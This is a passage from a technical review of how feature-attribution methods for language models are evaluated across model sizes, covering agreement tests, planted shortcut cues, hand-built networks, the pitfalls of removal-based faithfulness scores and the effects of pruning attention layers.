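On a server GPU sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second, LIME would take 0.6 seconds for the smaller model and 16 seconds for the larger one. On a device a hundredth as fast, LIME would take one minute for the smaller model and 27 minutes for the larger, while integrated gradients would take 6 seconds and just under 3 minutes. AttnLRP also needs only one backward pass for the input scores, so it takes about as little computation as input × gradient. ReAGent's computation is closer to LIME's. On OPT 6.7B it averaged 259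 steps per run, and Zhao and Shan used three runs. If each step needs one pass to score the replacement and another to check whether to stop, ReAGent needs about 1,550 passes for each explained token, not counting RoBERTa's.

When LIME alters only the prompt and keeps the answer fixed, one forward pass per altered copy gives the probability of every answer token. Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass at each step for every answer token that gets its own scores. For answers longer than about 19 tokens, integrated gradients with 50 steps therefore takes more compute than LIME with 1,000 copies. It also has to store the intermediate results of each forward pass, and memory may be scarce on a phone or laptop.

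Computing time is no longer a good reason to stop at 100 examples for classifiers the size of DeBERTaV3. Zhou and colleagues list 9,825 pairs in the e-SNLI test set. Running LIME on all of them with the 304-million-parameter model would take less than two hours on the same server GPU, even at 100 tokens per pair, which is a high estimate for e-SNLI. The standard error would shrink about tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.0025, small enough to show whether the rise of 0.052 that Heyen and colleagues measured is real.

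## Attribution tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests may favor methods that themselves work by replacing words, such as ReAGent. Tasks in which the important words are known in advance avoid this circularity. In "The keys near the cabinet ___", only "keys" should decide between "is" and "are", so a good method should score "keys" above "cabinet". Because the test is scored on the ranking of the words, a larger model does not score better just for being more confident. But the test is valid only if the model chose "are" because of "keys".

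### Number and gender agreement

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) reports such tests on three models trained on Wikipedia text: a Transformer (247 million parameters), an LSTM (162 million) and a QRNN (154 million). The last two are recurrent networks, an older design that carries information forward from word to word. Ding and Koehn tested number agreement with 6,280 sentence openings made from templates and 1,448 from real text. They tested gender agreement with 1,000 template openings, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where "she" should depend on "bride", and with 586 longer passages.

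The choice of the next word depends on more than grammar. In "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes a plural verb likely, while "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with one trained to output only singular or plural (or masculine or feminine), and explained that output. An explanation passed if the noun it scored highest had the number or gender that the model had answered, even when that answer was wrong.

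The tests compared gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 30 noisy copies of the input. On the number templates, where guessing passes half the time, gradient × input passed 30.4% of the time on the LSTM, while SmoothGrad passed 95.0%. SmoothGrad was also the best method for the Transformer on all four datasets, passing 84.2% to 99.4% of the time. No method passed more than 80% of the time on the QRNN.

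Ding and Koehn called this pass rate plausibility and added two tests of faithfulness. The input-consistency test swaps nouns without changing the grammar, for example "grandmother" for "aunt", and measures the correlation between the old and new scores. The model-consistency test compares a model's attributions with those of a smaller student distilled from it, on the assumption that the two work in similar ways.

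### What changed in the distilled models

The LSTM and QRNN students each had one layer fewer than their teachers, while the Transformer student had 4 layers and its teacher had 16. The table compares teacher and student on the template datasets, using the method that did best on the student. The best method was integrated gradients for the QRNN and SmoothGrad for the Transformer. For the LSTM, it was SmoothGrad on pass rates and integrated gradients on consistency. The consistency figures cover cases where the model gave the expected answer.

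| Measure | LSTM (162M → 130M) | QRNN (154M → 135M) | Transformer (247M → 96M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, number | 0.950 → 0.945 | 0.797 → 0.981 | 0.895 → 0.917 |
| Pass rate, gender | 0.984 → 0.948 | 0.768 → 0.974 | 0.994 → 0.997 |
| Input consistency, number | 0.736 → 0.628 | 0.448 → 0.733 | 0.604 → 0.569 |
| Input consistency, gender | 0.735 → 0.820 | 0.499 → 0.891 | 0.775 → 0.932 |

Ding and Koehn concluded that the methods performed better on the smaller models, but their evidence comes largely from the QRNN. For the other two networks, four figures rose and four fell. Size probably didn't cause the QRNN's improvement, since the student had only 12% fewer parameters. Either the missing layer or the distillation could explain it, and there are no scores for a three-layer QRNN trained without a teacher.

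Model consistency did not follow size either. The Transformer lost 61% of its parameters, yet SmoothGrad's scores for teacher and student correlated at 0.58 to 0.69 across the four datasets. For the QRNN, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.14. Low consistency may only mean that the student works differently from its teacher. It can also accompany an improvement. Integrated gradients' scores had to change for the method to pass far more often on the QRNN student than on its teacher.

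Ding and Koehn also trained Transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and different numbers of attention heads, embedding sizes and layer widths. Integrated gradients generally worked better on deeper models. SmoothGrad worked better on shallower ones for number agreement, but depth made little difference to it on the long gender passages. They found no clear pattern for heads or width. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to which method will work, because models of the same size can differ in depth. Two of their models had 96.1 million parameters each, one with 4 wide layers and the other with 8 narrow ones.

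### When every method picks the wrong noun

One test sentence began "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The next verb must be singular to agree with "fact", and the distilled Transformer correctly predicted "singular". All three attribution methods gave the highest score to "recovery" rather than "fact". They still passed the test because "recovery" is also singular. So when a real sentence has several nouns, passing the test doesn't show that the method found the subject.

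The methods may have failed here. Or the model may have relied on "recovery", the nearest noun, and been right by luck, in which case the attributions were faithful. The three methods agree, but this doesn't settle which happened, since they all use gradients and could share an error. A better check would be to change the end of the sentence to "there were recoveries". If the model then switched to "plural", it was relying on the wrong noun. Ding and Koehn left such unexpected cues to future work.

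These models probably relied on unexpected cues often. Even the full-size Transformer gave the grammatically correct answer on only 59% of the number templates, so it often followed something other than the subject. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because if a small model is worse at grammar, a faithful method will point to the subject less often and score lower on the test.

### The subject test on newer models

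Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version of the test in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, counting only the verb's actual subject as the right answer. They took about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences with at least one misleading noun between subject and verb, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. They left out sentences that the model got wrong, which removes the clearest cases of reliance on another noun but not those where the model relied on another noun and still chose the right verb form.

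The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. AttnLRP is the method Tan and colleagues used on Qwen3, and LRP is an earlier version that treats the attention weights as fixed. ALTI-Logit adds up what each token contributes through the attention layers. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT. The plain gradient method uses only the size of the gradient.

| Method | BERT 110M → 340M | GPT-2 124M → 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B → 3B |
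|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 → 0.641 | 0.705 → 0.779 | 0.884 → 0.885 |
| LRP | 0.688 → 0.560 | 0.738 → 0.823 | 0.690 → 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 → 0.885 | 0.690 → 0.614 |
| Gradient | 0.775 → 0.555 | 0.592 → 0.579 | 0.283 → 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 → 0.212 | 0.262 → 0.321 | 0.365 → 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

With this many sentences, the standard errors are about 0.003 or less, so most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Every method did worse on the larger BERT, while most did better on the larger GPT-2. The Llama results were mixed. AttnLRP's figure in the table barely changed, but its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the subject always comes first, fell from 0.814 to 0.764. Even so, ALTI-Logit did best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, so testing on the smaller model would have identified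 the best method for the larger one in the same family, though not for models in another family. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the families differ so much.

The "known" answer can be wrong. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 on that benchmark, and 0.81 when Arras and colleagues used the verb's own subject, which they identified with an automatic parser. The parser also makes some mistakes.

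*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a task in which the model must choose a name. After "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the answer should be "Anna", and earlier work on GPT-2 had found attention heads that use the repeated "Tom" to suppress that name. In every Pythia model tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention of the repeated name got less credit than the first, and at three of the five sizes the second mention's credit was negative. This suggests that attribution can detect the same mechanism across a wide range of model sizes, but the scores could not establish which attribution method was best, because nobody knows exactly how much credit each name should get.

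### Planting the cue

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made sure the model used the expected cue by planting it. They added examples containing invented tokens to three text-classification datasets and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label, and in another, the order of two tokens did.

They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that words marked by people cannot provide this kind of control.

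Plain gradients placed 87% to 100% of the planted tokens at the top of the ranking for BERT, but only about half of them for an LSTM when the rule involved two tokens. Gradient × input found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT. In the subject test of Arras and colleagues, the plain gradient also beat gradient × input by a wide margin on BERT. On Llama, however, the plain gradient was barely better than random, so advice based on BERT would not have applied to Llama.

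Results also depended on the method's settings. On BERT, integrated gradients found 29% of single-token cues in short movie reviews with an all-zero baseline and 71% with the mask token as the baseline. Bastings and colleagues tested only one size of BERT and warned that models of other sizes might give different results. An invented token that fully determines the label is also much easier to spot than most cues in ordinary text.

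### Hand-built networks and artificial grammars

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTM networks by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains certain pairs in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two LSTMs that solve it perfectly, one that keeps seven counters and one that moves through a fixed set of states. He then repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest attribution score until no such pair was left. This requires deleting 42.7% of the string on average with ideal scores and 96.1% with random scores.

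Integrated gradients needed 47.5% on the counting network, which is close to ideal, but 94.9% on the other, which is close to random. The two networks give the same answer to every string, so the difference comes entirely from how they compute it. The method's results could also differ between a small and a large language model that solve a task in different ways, even if both always answer correctly.

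Knowing the rule doesn't always settle what the scores should be. In the string "aacb", Hao expected both copies of "a" to get credit because each forms a pair with "b". Removing one letter at a time gives both a score of zero, because the other "a" still forms a pair with "b". Hao counted these zeros as an error, but they correctly measure the effect of removing one letter.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained tiny networks on artificial grammars until they made no mistakes. They reasoned that only a network that had learned the rule could be perfect. One grammar consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and the LSTM for it has only about 2,000 parameters. Since the rule concerns pairs of brackets, they tested methods that score pairs of symbols. The simplest removes two symbols together and records the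 change in output:

$$\Gamma_{i,j}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

They ranked each symbol's possible partners by this score. A result of 1 means the true partner always came first, and random scores give about 0.5.

The results depended heavily on what replaced the removed symbols. On the bracket task, this method scored 0.684 with all-zero embeddings but 1.000 when Jumelet and Zuidema replaced round brackets with square ones and square ones with round. Two Shapley-based methods improved from 0.555 to 1.000 and from 0.583 to 0.999. Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs, never scored above 0.837.

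Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa-base, which is roughly 60,000 times larger, after training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. This time they scored the methods against each word's parent in a grammatical parse. All-zero embeddings, which had done poorly on the brackets, gave the Shapley-based methods their best scores (0.746 and 0.741). With words replaced by samples from real text, which had worked well on the brackets (0.938), simple pair removal scored at chance (0.491). Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem". The methods may not carry over to larger models, or RoBERTa may rely less on these grammatical links than the researchers assumed.

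### Planted mechanisms in models of up to 7 billion parameters

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted a known mechanism inside full-size language models. They studied interventions on a model's internal representations rather than scores for input words. A typical intervention changes the representation of a sentence about "keys" to resemble that of a sentence about a single "key". If the model then answers "is", a researcher may conclude that this representation encodes whether the noun is singular or plural.

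Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to the models. These pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to see whether an intervention had succeeded through the model's own mechanism or the planted one. They focused on distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the internal direction that best changes the answer.

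For number agreement, the planted pathways dominated at most 7% of successful interventions in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures cover the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their normal range. Testing only GPT-2 small would therefore have revealed little of the problem in the larger models. For gender agreement, the share was high in all four models (81–100%).

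These figures apply only when a hidden pathway exists and don't measure how often one occurs naturally. Liu and Chen found that, in unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But their check would miss a pathway whose units each stay within that range. When they planted such pathways, the check detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which the answer depended on them.

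## Why removal scores from different models are hard to compare

Few tasks have a known right answer, so most comparisons between models rely on removal tests. A removal score depends both on which words the explanation picked and on how the model's output changes without them. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) took the words or sentences that people had marked as evidence in six datasets and computed removal scores for the same text on four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. The marked text generally had better comprehensiveness on RoBERTa than on the simplest models, but in five of the six datasets it had worse sufficiency on RoBERTa than on logistic regression or random forests.

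Researchers often compare removal scores across models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies from leading machine learning venues that do this.

### Confidence

Suppose two sentiment models both call a review negative, and removing the word "dull" weakens that answer equally in both. Each model computes a raw score for its answer, the logit *z*, and with two labels it converts this to a probability:

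$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When a model is almost certain, even a sizeable change in the logit barely changes the probability. In model A, removing "dull" lowers the logit from 4 to 2 and the probability from 0.982 to 0.881. In model B, it lowers the logit from 1 to −1 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.269. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is therefore 0.10 for model A and 0.46 for model B, although removing the word lowered the logit by 2 in both.

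A more confident model can also score higher. If removing the words lowers the logit by 8, the probability falls by 0.96 in model A but by only 0.73 in model B, because B's probability started at about 0.73. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that comprehensiveness can never exceed the model's original confidence. High confidence therefore lowers the score when the removed words have a moderate effect on the logit and raises it when they have a very large one.

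*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions the option of using the logit instead of the probability. This would give models A and B the same score, but logits have no common scale across models either. If we doubled all of a model's logits, it would give the same answers and the words would keep their order of importance, but every drop in the logit would be twice as large.

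### Text unlike the training data

Removing words produces text that a model has rarely or never seen in training, such as "The film was" or a row of mask tokens. Hooker and colleagues objected that performance may then fall because the text is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue instead that removing the words certainly caused the drop in a given trained model. But because the model did not learn in training how to respond to such text, its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Two copies of a model that differ only in their starting weights could therefore get different scores for the same explanation.

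Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how much removal scores can differ between similar models. They used eight existing classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa (about 110 and 125 million parameters) for each of four datasets. They ranked each text's tokens by integrated gradients, then replaced them one by one with an unknown-word marker, starting with the highest-scored, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced. A text whose label never changes counts as zero.

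| Dataset | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

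On the Wikipedia comments, the two models are about equally accurate, but fidelity is more than twice as high for BERT. This doesn't mean that integrated gradients explains BERT better, because RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, and each of those counts as zero. The other 14% must have an average fidelity of about 84 (11.8 / 0.14), which means RoBERTa's label changed after only 16% of the tokens were removed, on average. The same calculation for BERT gives about 33, which means its label changed after about two-thirds of the tokens were removed.

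The gap probably reflects how each model labels a string of unknown words. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and BERT changed its label on 91% of the comments tested. We would expect this if BERT labels such strings toxic and RoBERTa labels them harmless.

Masking more words doesn't always lower a model's confidence in its answer. One classifier was 99.1% confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Its confidence fell to 71.7% when Crothers and colleagues masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", then rose to 94.8% when they also masked "The" and "and".

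Further training can greatly change a model's fidelity without changing its size. Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a mix of ordinary texts and texts altered to fool them, using four kinds of alteration. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, fidelity on ordinary comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9. On movie reviews, it stayed within four points of the original for both models. Yoo and Qi had earlier suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT because it scored lower on such measures. Crothers and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model behaves on masked text.

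Hsia and colleagues deliberately raised removal scores by combining a BERT classifier with a detector for incomplete text. On complete movie reviews, adding the detector changed neither the answers nor the explanations. When the detector recognized that the explanation's words were missing, the model's confidence in its original answer dropped to zero. Comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random explanations scored 0.65 on the combined model, higher than LIME's 0.38 on the unmodified classifier. Ordinary models have no such detector, but the experiment shows that two models can give the same answers on every complete text and still get very different removal scores.

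### Tasks in which missing words change little

Deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier that keeps labeling it harmless is therefore correct, but it will get a low fidelity score however good the explanation is. According to Crothers and colleagues, masking words until the label changes is similar to a simple adversarial attack. If so, a low score may be a sign that the classifier is robust.

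Neutral sentence pairs pose the same problem, which Heyen and colleagues blamed for the low comprehensiveness of these pairs on DeBERTaV3. Their scores by label show that it is only part of the story:

| Label | MNLI, 22M → 304M | e-SNLI, 22M → 304M |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.810 → 0.939 | 0.805 → 0.759 |
| Entailment | 0.759 → 0.750 | 0.713 → 0.809 |
| Neutral | 0.788 → 0.789 | 0.663 → 0.768 |

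On MNLI, entailment scored lower than neutral at both of these sizes. The overall rise on MNLI from the smallest to the largest model came entirely from contradictions, which rose by about three standard errors. On e-SNLI, which poses the same task, contradictions fell and the other two labels rose, though none of these changes reaches two standard errors. A test set with more contradictions would have shown a larger effect of model size on MNLI and a smaller one on e-SNLI.

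Carton and colleagues proposed a correction for models that lean toward one answer by default. They divide comprehensiveness by the "null difference", which is the model's confidence in its answer on the full text minus its confidence in the same answer on an empty text. If a model is 95% sure that a comment contains no personal attack, and 90% sure when the comment is empty, the null difference is 0.05, so a comprehensiveness of 0.04 becomes 0.8.

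On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, RoBERTa's comprehensiveness was higher for refuted claims than for supported ones, and the correction removed most of that gap. Gaps between labels remained on movie reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, so default answers were not the only cause. The correction also magnifies noise when the null difference is small.

### Comparing with random words

Another remedy is to score random attributions on each model and report how much better the explanation scores. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) does this by removing words step by step and plotting the model's performance. Its score is based on the area between the curve for the explanation's ordering and the curve for a random ordering. Zhao and Aletras instead divided each explanation's score by the score for a random attribution.

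How two models compare depends on whether the removal score measures the change in logit or in probability. Suppose that removing a random word lowers the logit by 0.5 in both model A and model B. The probability then falls by 0.011 in model A and 0.109 in model B.

| Comparison with a random word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit, "dull" / random word | 2 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness minus random | 0.09 | 0.35 |
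| Comprehensiveness divided by random | 8.9 | 4.3 |

Subtraction makes the explanation look better on model B and division makes it look better on model A, even though the effects on the logit are identical. A win rate, the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats, avoids this problem because a larger drop in the logit always means a larger drop in the probability. However, it counts narrow and wide wins equally.

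*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested two attribution methods, attention and gradients, on seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. It kept the top-scored 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and compared the model's remaining confidence with the results for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate, or how often the top-scored tokens beat the random ones, was below 50% in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of them for gradients. With 500 texts per dataset, a method no better than random would usually land within about 2.5 points of 50%, so around four of the 18 may be due to chance. In the others, the top-scored tokens did worse than random ones, which a raw score would not have shown.

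Raw scores can be very high even when random selections do better. In a related test that removed reasoning steps instead of words, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness score of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of only 19% against random selections.

However, a random baseline doesn't remove the effect of unfamiliar text. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. Attention's win rate on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6% for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) but stayed at about 77% for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Attention therefore looks more faithful on Llama than on Qwen when the unselected tokens are deleted, but much less faithful when they are replaced.

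### Scaling by the best and worst reachable scores

Edin and colleagues showed that even perfect explanations can get different scores on different models. They used area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the drop in output averaged over all the steps as tokens are removed one at a time in order of importance. For example, two models might each add up the contributions of four words. In the first, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the total drop after each step is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. In the second, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second gets a higher score because its model relies on fewer words.

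Backup words lower the maximum score further. If either of two words is enough to support part of the answer, removing one has no effect until the other is removed too. In one example with two such pairs, the highest reachable score was 0.6, compared with 0.925 for a model that needed both words of each pair.

On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal to find the highest and lowest reachable scores. The highest averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp (both about 110 million parameters). A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible on the first model but poor on the second. They therefore proposed rescaling each score:

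$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful. On AG News, a topic-classification dataset, model rankings by comprehensiveness before and after rescaling had a rank correlation of only 0.25. Some differences between models remained after rescaling, such as on longer Yelp reviews, where the best method scored 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well, but they haven't tested this.

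Rescaling gives every perfect ranking a score of 1, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of a model's confidence on the scores of imperfect rankings. Suppose removing each of three words lowers the logit by 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively in both model A and model B, and an explanation swaps the first two. The raw scores are 0.21 for model A and 0.50 for model B. The rescaled scores are 0.75 and 0.62, so the same mistake lowers the rescaled score more on model B.

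The limits found by the search can also reflect a model's odd reactions to incomplete text. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words in its input with the token that marks the end of a text. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, perhaps because removing even unimportant words this way disturbed the model.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. For texts longer than about 12 words, Edin and colleagues used a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. With BERT on an A100 GPU, this took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and 10 minutes for 512 tokens. The time grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need more than an hour for 100 tokens. For AG News, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five, which takes 200 times as much computation.

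### Training on masked text

Incomplete text is less of a problem if the model has seen it in training. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. With this training, the comprehensiveness of LIME on BERT-base (110 million parameters) fell from 0.520 to 0.363 on BoolQ and from 0.339 to 0.221 on FEVER. Much of the original scores may therefore have come from the effect of unfamiliar text on the model. However, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.340 to 0.432 on SNLI.

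Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large (125 and 355 million parameters) on 16 datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. Accuracy on complete text didn't fall, but the models needed up to about twice as much training, and RoBERTa-large sometimes failed to converge on artificial tasks. When every token was masked, ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the models trained on masked text did not.

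Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether masked texts differed from the model's training data. With few exceptions, they found no sign of a difference after masked training, though the test cannot rule one out.

This remedy requires retraining, so it cannot help explain a model already in use. A study of model size would have to train every size in the same way. Madsen and colleagues tested only models that already had a mask token, which most generative models lack. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steerling-8B, a generative model from Guide Labs, learns to handle masked text during its original training. Masked training also doesn't solve the confidence problem, because two models can handle missing words equally well and still differ in the confidence of their predictions.

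### Comparisons that still work

Removal scores are still useful for ranking explanation methods on one model, because the model's confidence and its reactions to missing words are the same for every method. In Edin and colleagues' experiments on longer texts, the rankings of methods before and after rescaling had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Rescaling cannot change the order of the methods on a single text, because they share the same limits. The order changes slightly only when scores are averaged over texts with different limits.

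These rankings also let readers compare model sizes indirectly. If LIME beats integrated gradients at both 22 million and 304 million parameters, the same choice of method works for both sizes, even though the scores can't be compared directly.

The removal procedure and the prompt still need to stay fixed. On Llama 3.2 and e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention scored slightly higher than gradients when they deleted tokens (86.4% to 83.7%) but far lower when they replaced them (42.6% to 83.4%). On GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), attention led by 10.7 points on movie-review sentences with one prompt and trailed by 11.8 with another. Shanklin and colleagues also proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A ranking is more trustworthy if it holds under both measures and more than one way of removing words.

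Comparing a model before and after a change such as pruning is also reasonable if the researcher uses the same texts and tracks confidence, which pruning can alter. If pruning lowers model A's logit on the full review from 4 to 3, and removing "dull" still lowers it by 2, comprehensiveness rises from 0.10 to 0.22. Without the confidence figures, pruning would seem to have made the explanation twice as faithful.

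## Pruned and quantized models compared with their originals

A pruned or quantized model shares its training data, tokenizer and most of its structure with the original. Comparing the two models' explanation scores text by text cancels out differences between texts, which makes small effects easier to detect. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed one attention layer from Mistral 7B, and LIME's average comprehensiveness on 200 BoolQ questions rose from 0.344 to 0.347, a statistically significant change. Heyen and colleagues, who compared separately trained DeBERTaV3 models on 100 examples, could not establish that a larger rise, of 0.038, was real.

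This design still leaves several things uncontrolled. Compression can change a model's confidence and how it reacts to missing words, both of which affect removal scores. It can also change the model's answer. LIME explains whichever answer the model gives, so a researcher may be comparing one model's reasons for "yes" with the other's reasons for "no". This can happen even when the two models have similar accuracy, because gains on some texts can offset losses on others. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of BERT with pruning and 30 without, and compared the majority answers. Pruning half of the weights changed the majority answer for 5% to 26% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, depending on the pruning method. Across their datasets, the affected texts were generally longer and harder to read, and even the unpruned models did worse on them.

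Experiments on compressed models are also weak evidence about models that were small when trained. Quantization leaves the number of parameters unchanged, and removing attention layers reduces it only modestly. In Llama-2 7B, each attention layer has about 67 million parameters, so removing 16 of the 32 takes out about 1.1 billion, or 16% of the model. In Llama-3 8B, which has smaller attention layers, the same cut removes about 8%. Such experiments therefore mostly measure the damage from compression, and only slightly the effect of having fewer parameters.

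### Removing attention layers

In the 2026 study, Tropeano and colleagues pruned Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and Qwen-3 4B and 8B. They measured how similar each attention layer's output was to its input on eight 2,048-token passages of web text. A layer that barely changes its input should matter little, so they removed up to 16 attention layers one at a time, starting with those whose input and output were most similar. They kept all the MLP layers, the other main type of layer. In earlier work, removing only four MLP layers had cut Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from over 0.6 to under 0.3.

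Their eight datasets were three sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the sentence pairs of RTE and three collections of reviews or tweets labeled by sentiment. At every pruning level, they ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on 200 texts per dataset with three random seeds. They then removed or kept the top 10% to 50% of tokens. The experiments took more than 6,000 GPU hours.

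Accuracy held up fairly well at first. With eight layers removed, it was usually within 0.06 of the original. With 16 removed, it had fallen by 0.15 to 0.26 on ARC Easy. But on BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness sometimes collapsed while accuracy barely moved:

| Model and layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, Kernel SHAP | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, Kernel SHAP |
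|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, none | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.153 |
| Llama-2, 7 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.145 | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| Llama-2, 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3, none | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.272 | 0.127 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3, 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.128 | 0.349 | 0.313 |
| Llama-3, 2 | 0.820 | 0.272 | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3, 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.125 | 0.177 |

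In Llama-2, removing the eighth layer halved LIME's comprehensiveness. Kernel SHAP's fell only slightly, from 0.118 to 0.096, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who measured only Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness would have seen little damage, but that score also had less room to fall, since it was far below LIME's on the original model.

Light pruning sometimes lowered explanation scores on Llama-3 more than heavier pruning did. Removing one layer cut LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, but with four layers removed it was 0.342. Scores also dipped on ARC Easy, OpenBookQA and RTE, and recovered by the time three layers were removed. Kernel SHAP's scores dipped too, so LIME's random sampling is not the cause. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that layers differ in how much useful signal and noise they carry, so the effect of pruning depends on which layers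 are removed.

### How much of the change comes from confidence

Tropeano and colleagues caution that pruning may lower a model's average confidence, which would tend to lower both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their tables don't list average confidence, but they do list each model's calibration error, which sets limits on it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the model's answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with *n_b* of the *n* answers in bin *b*:

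$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

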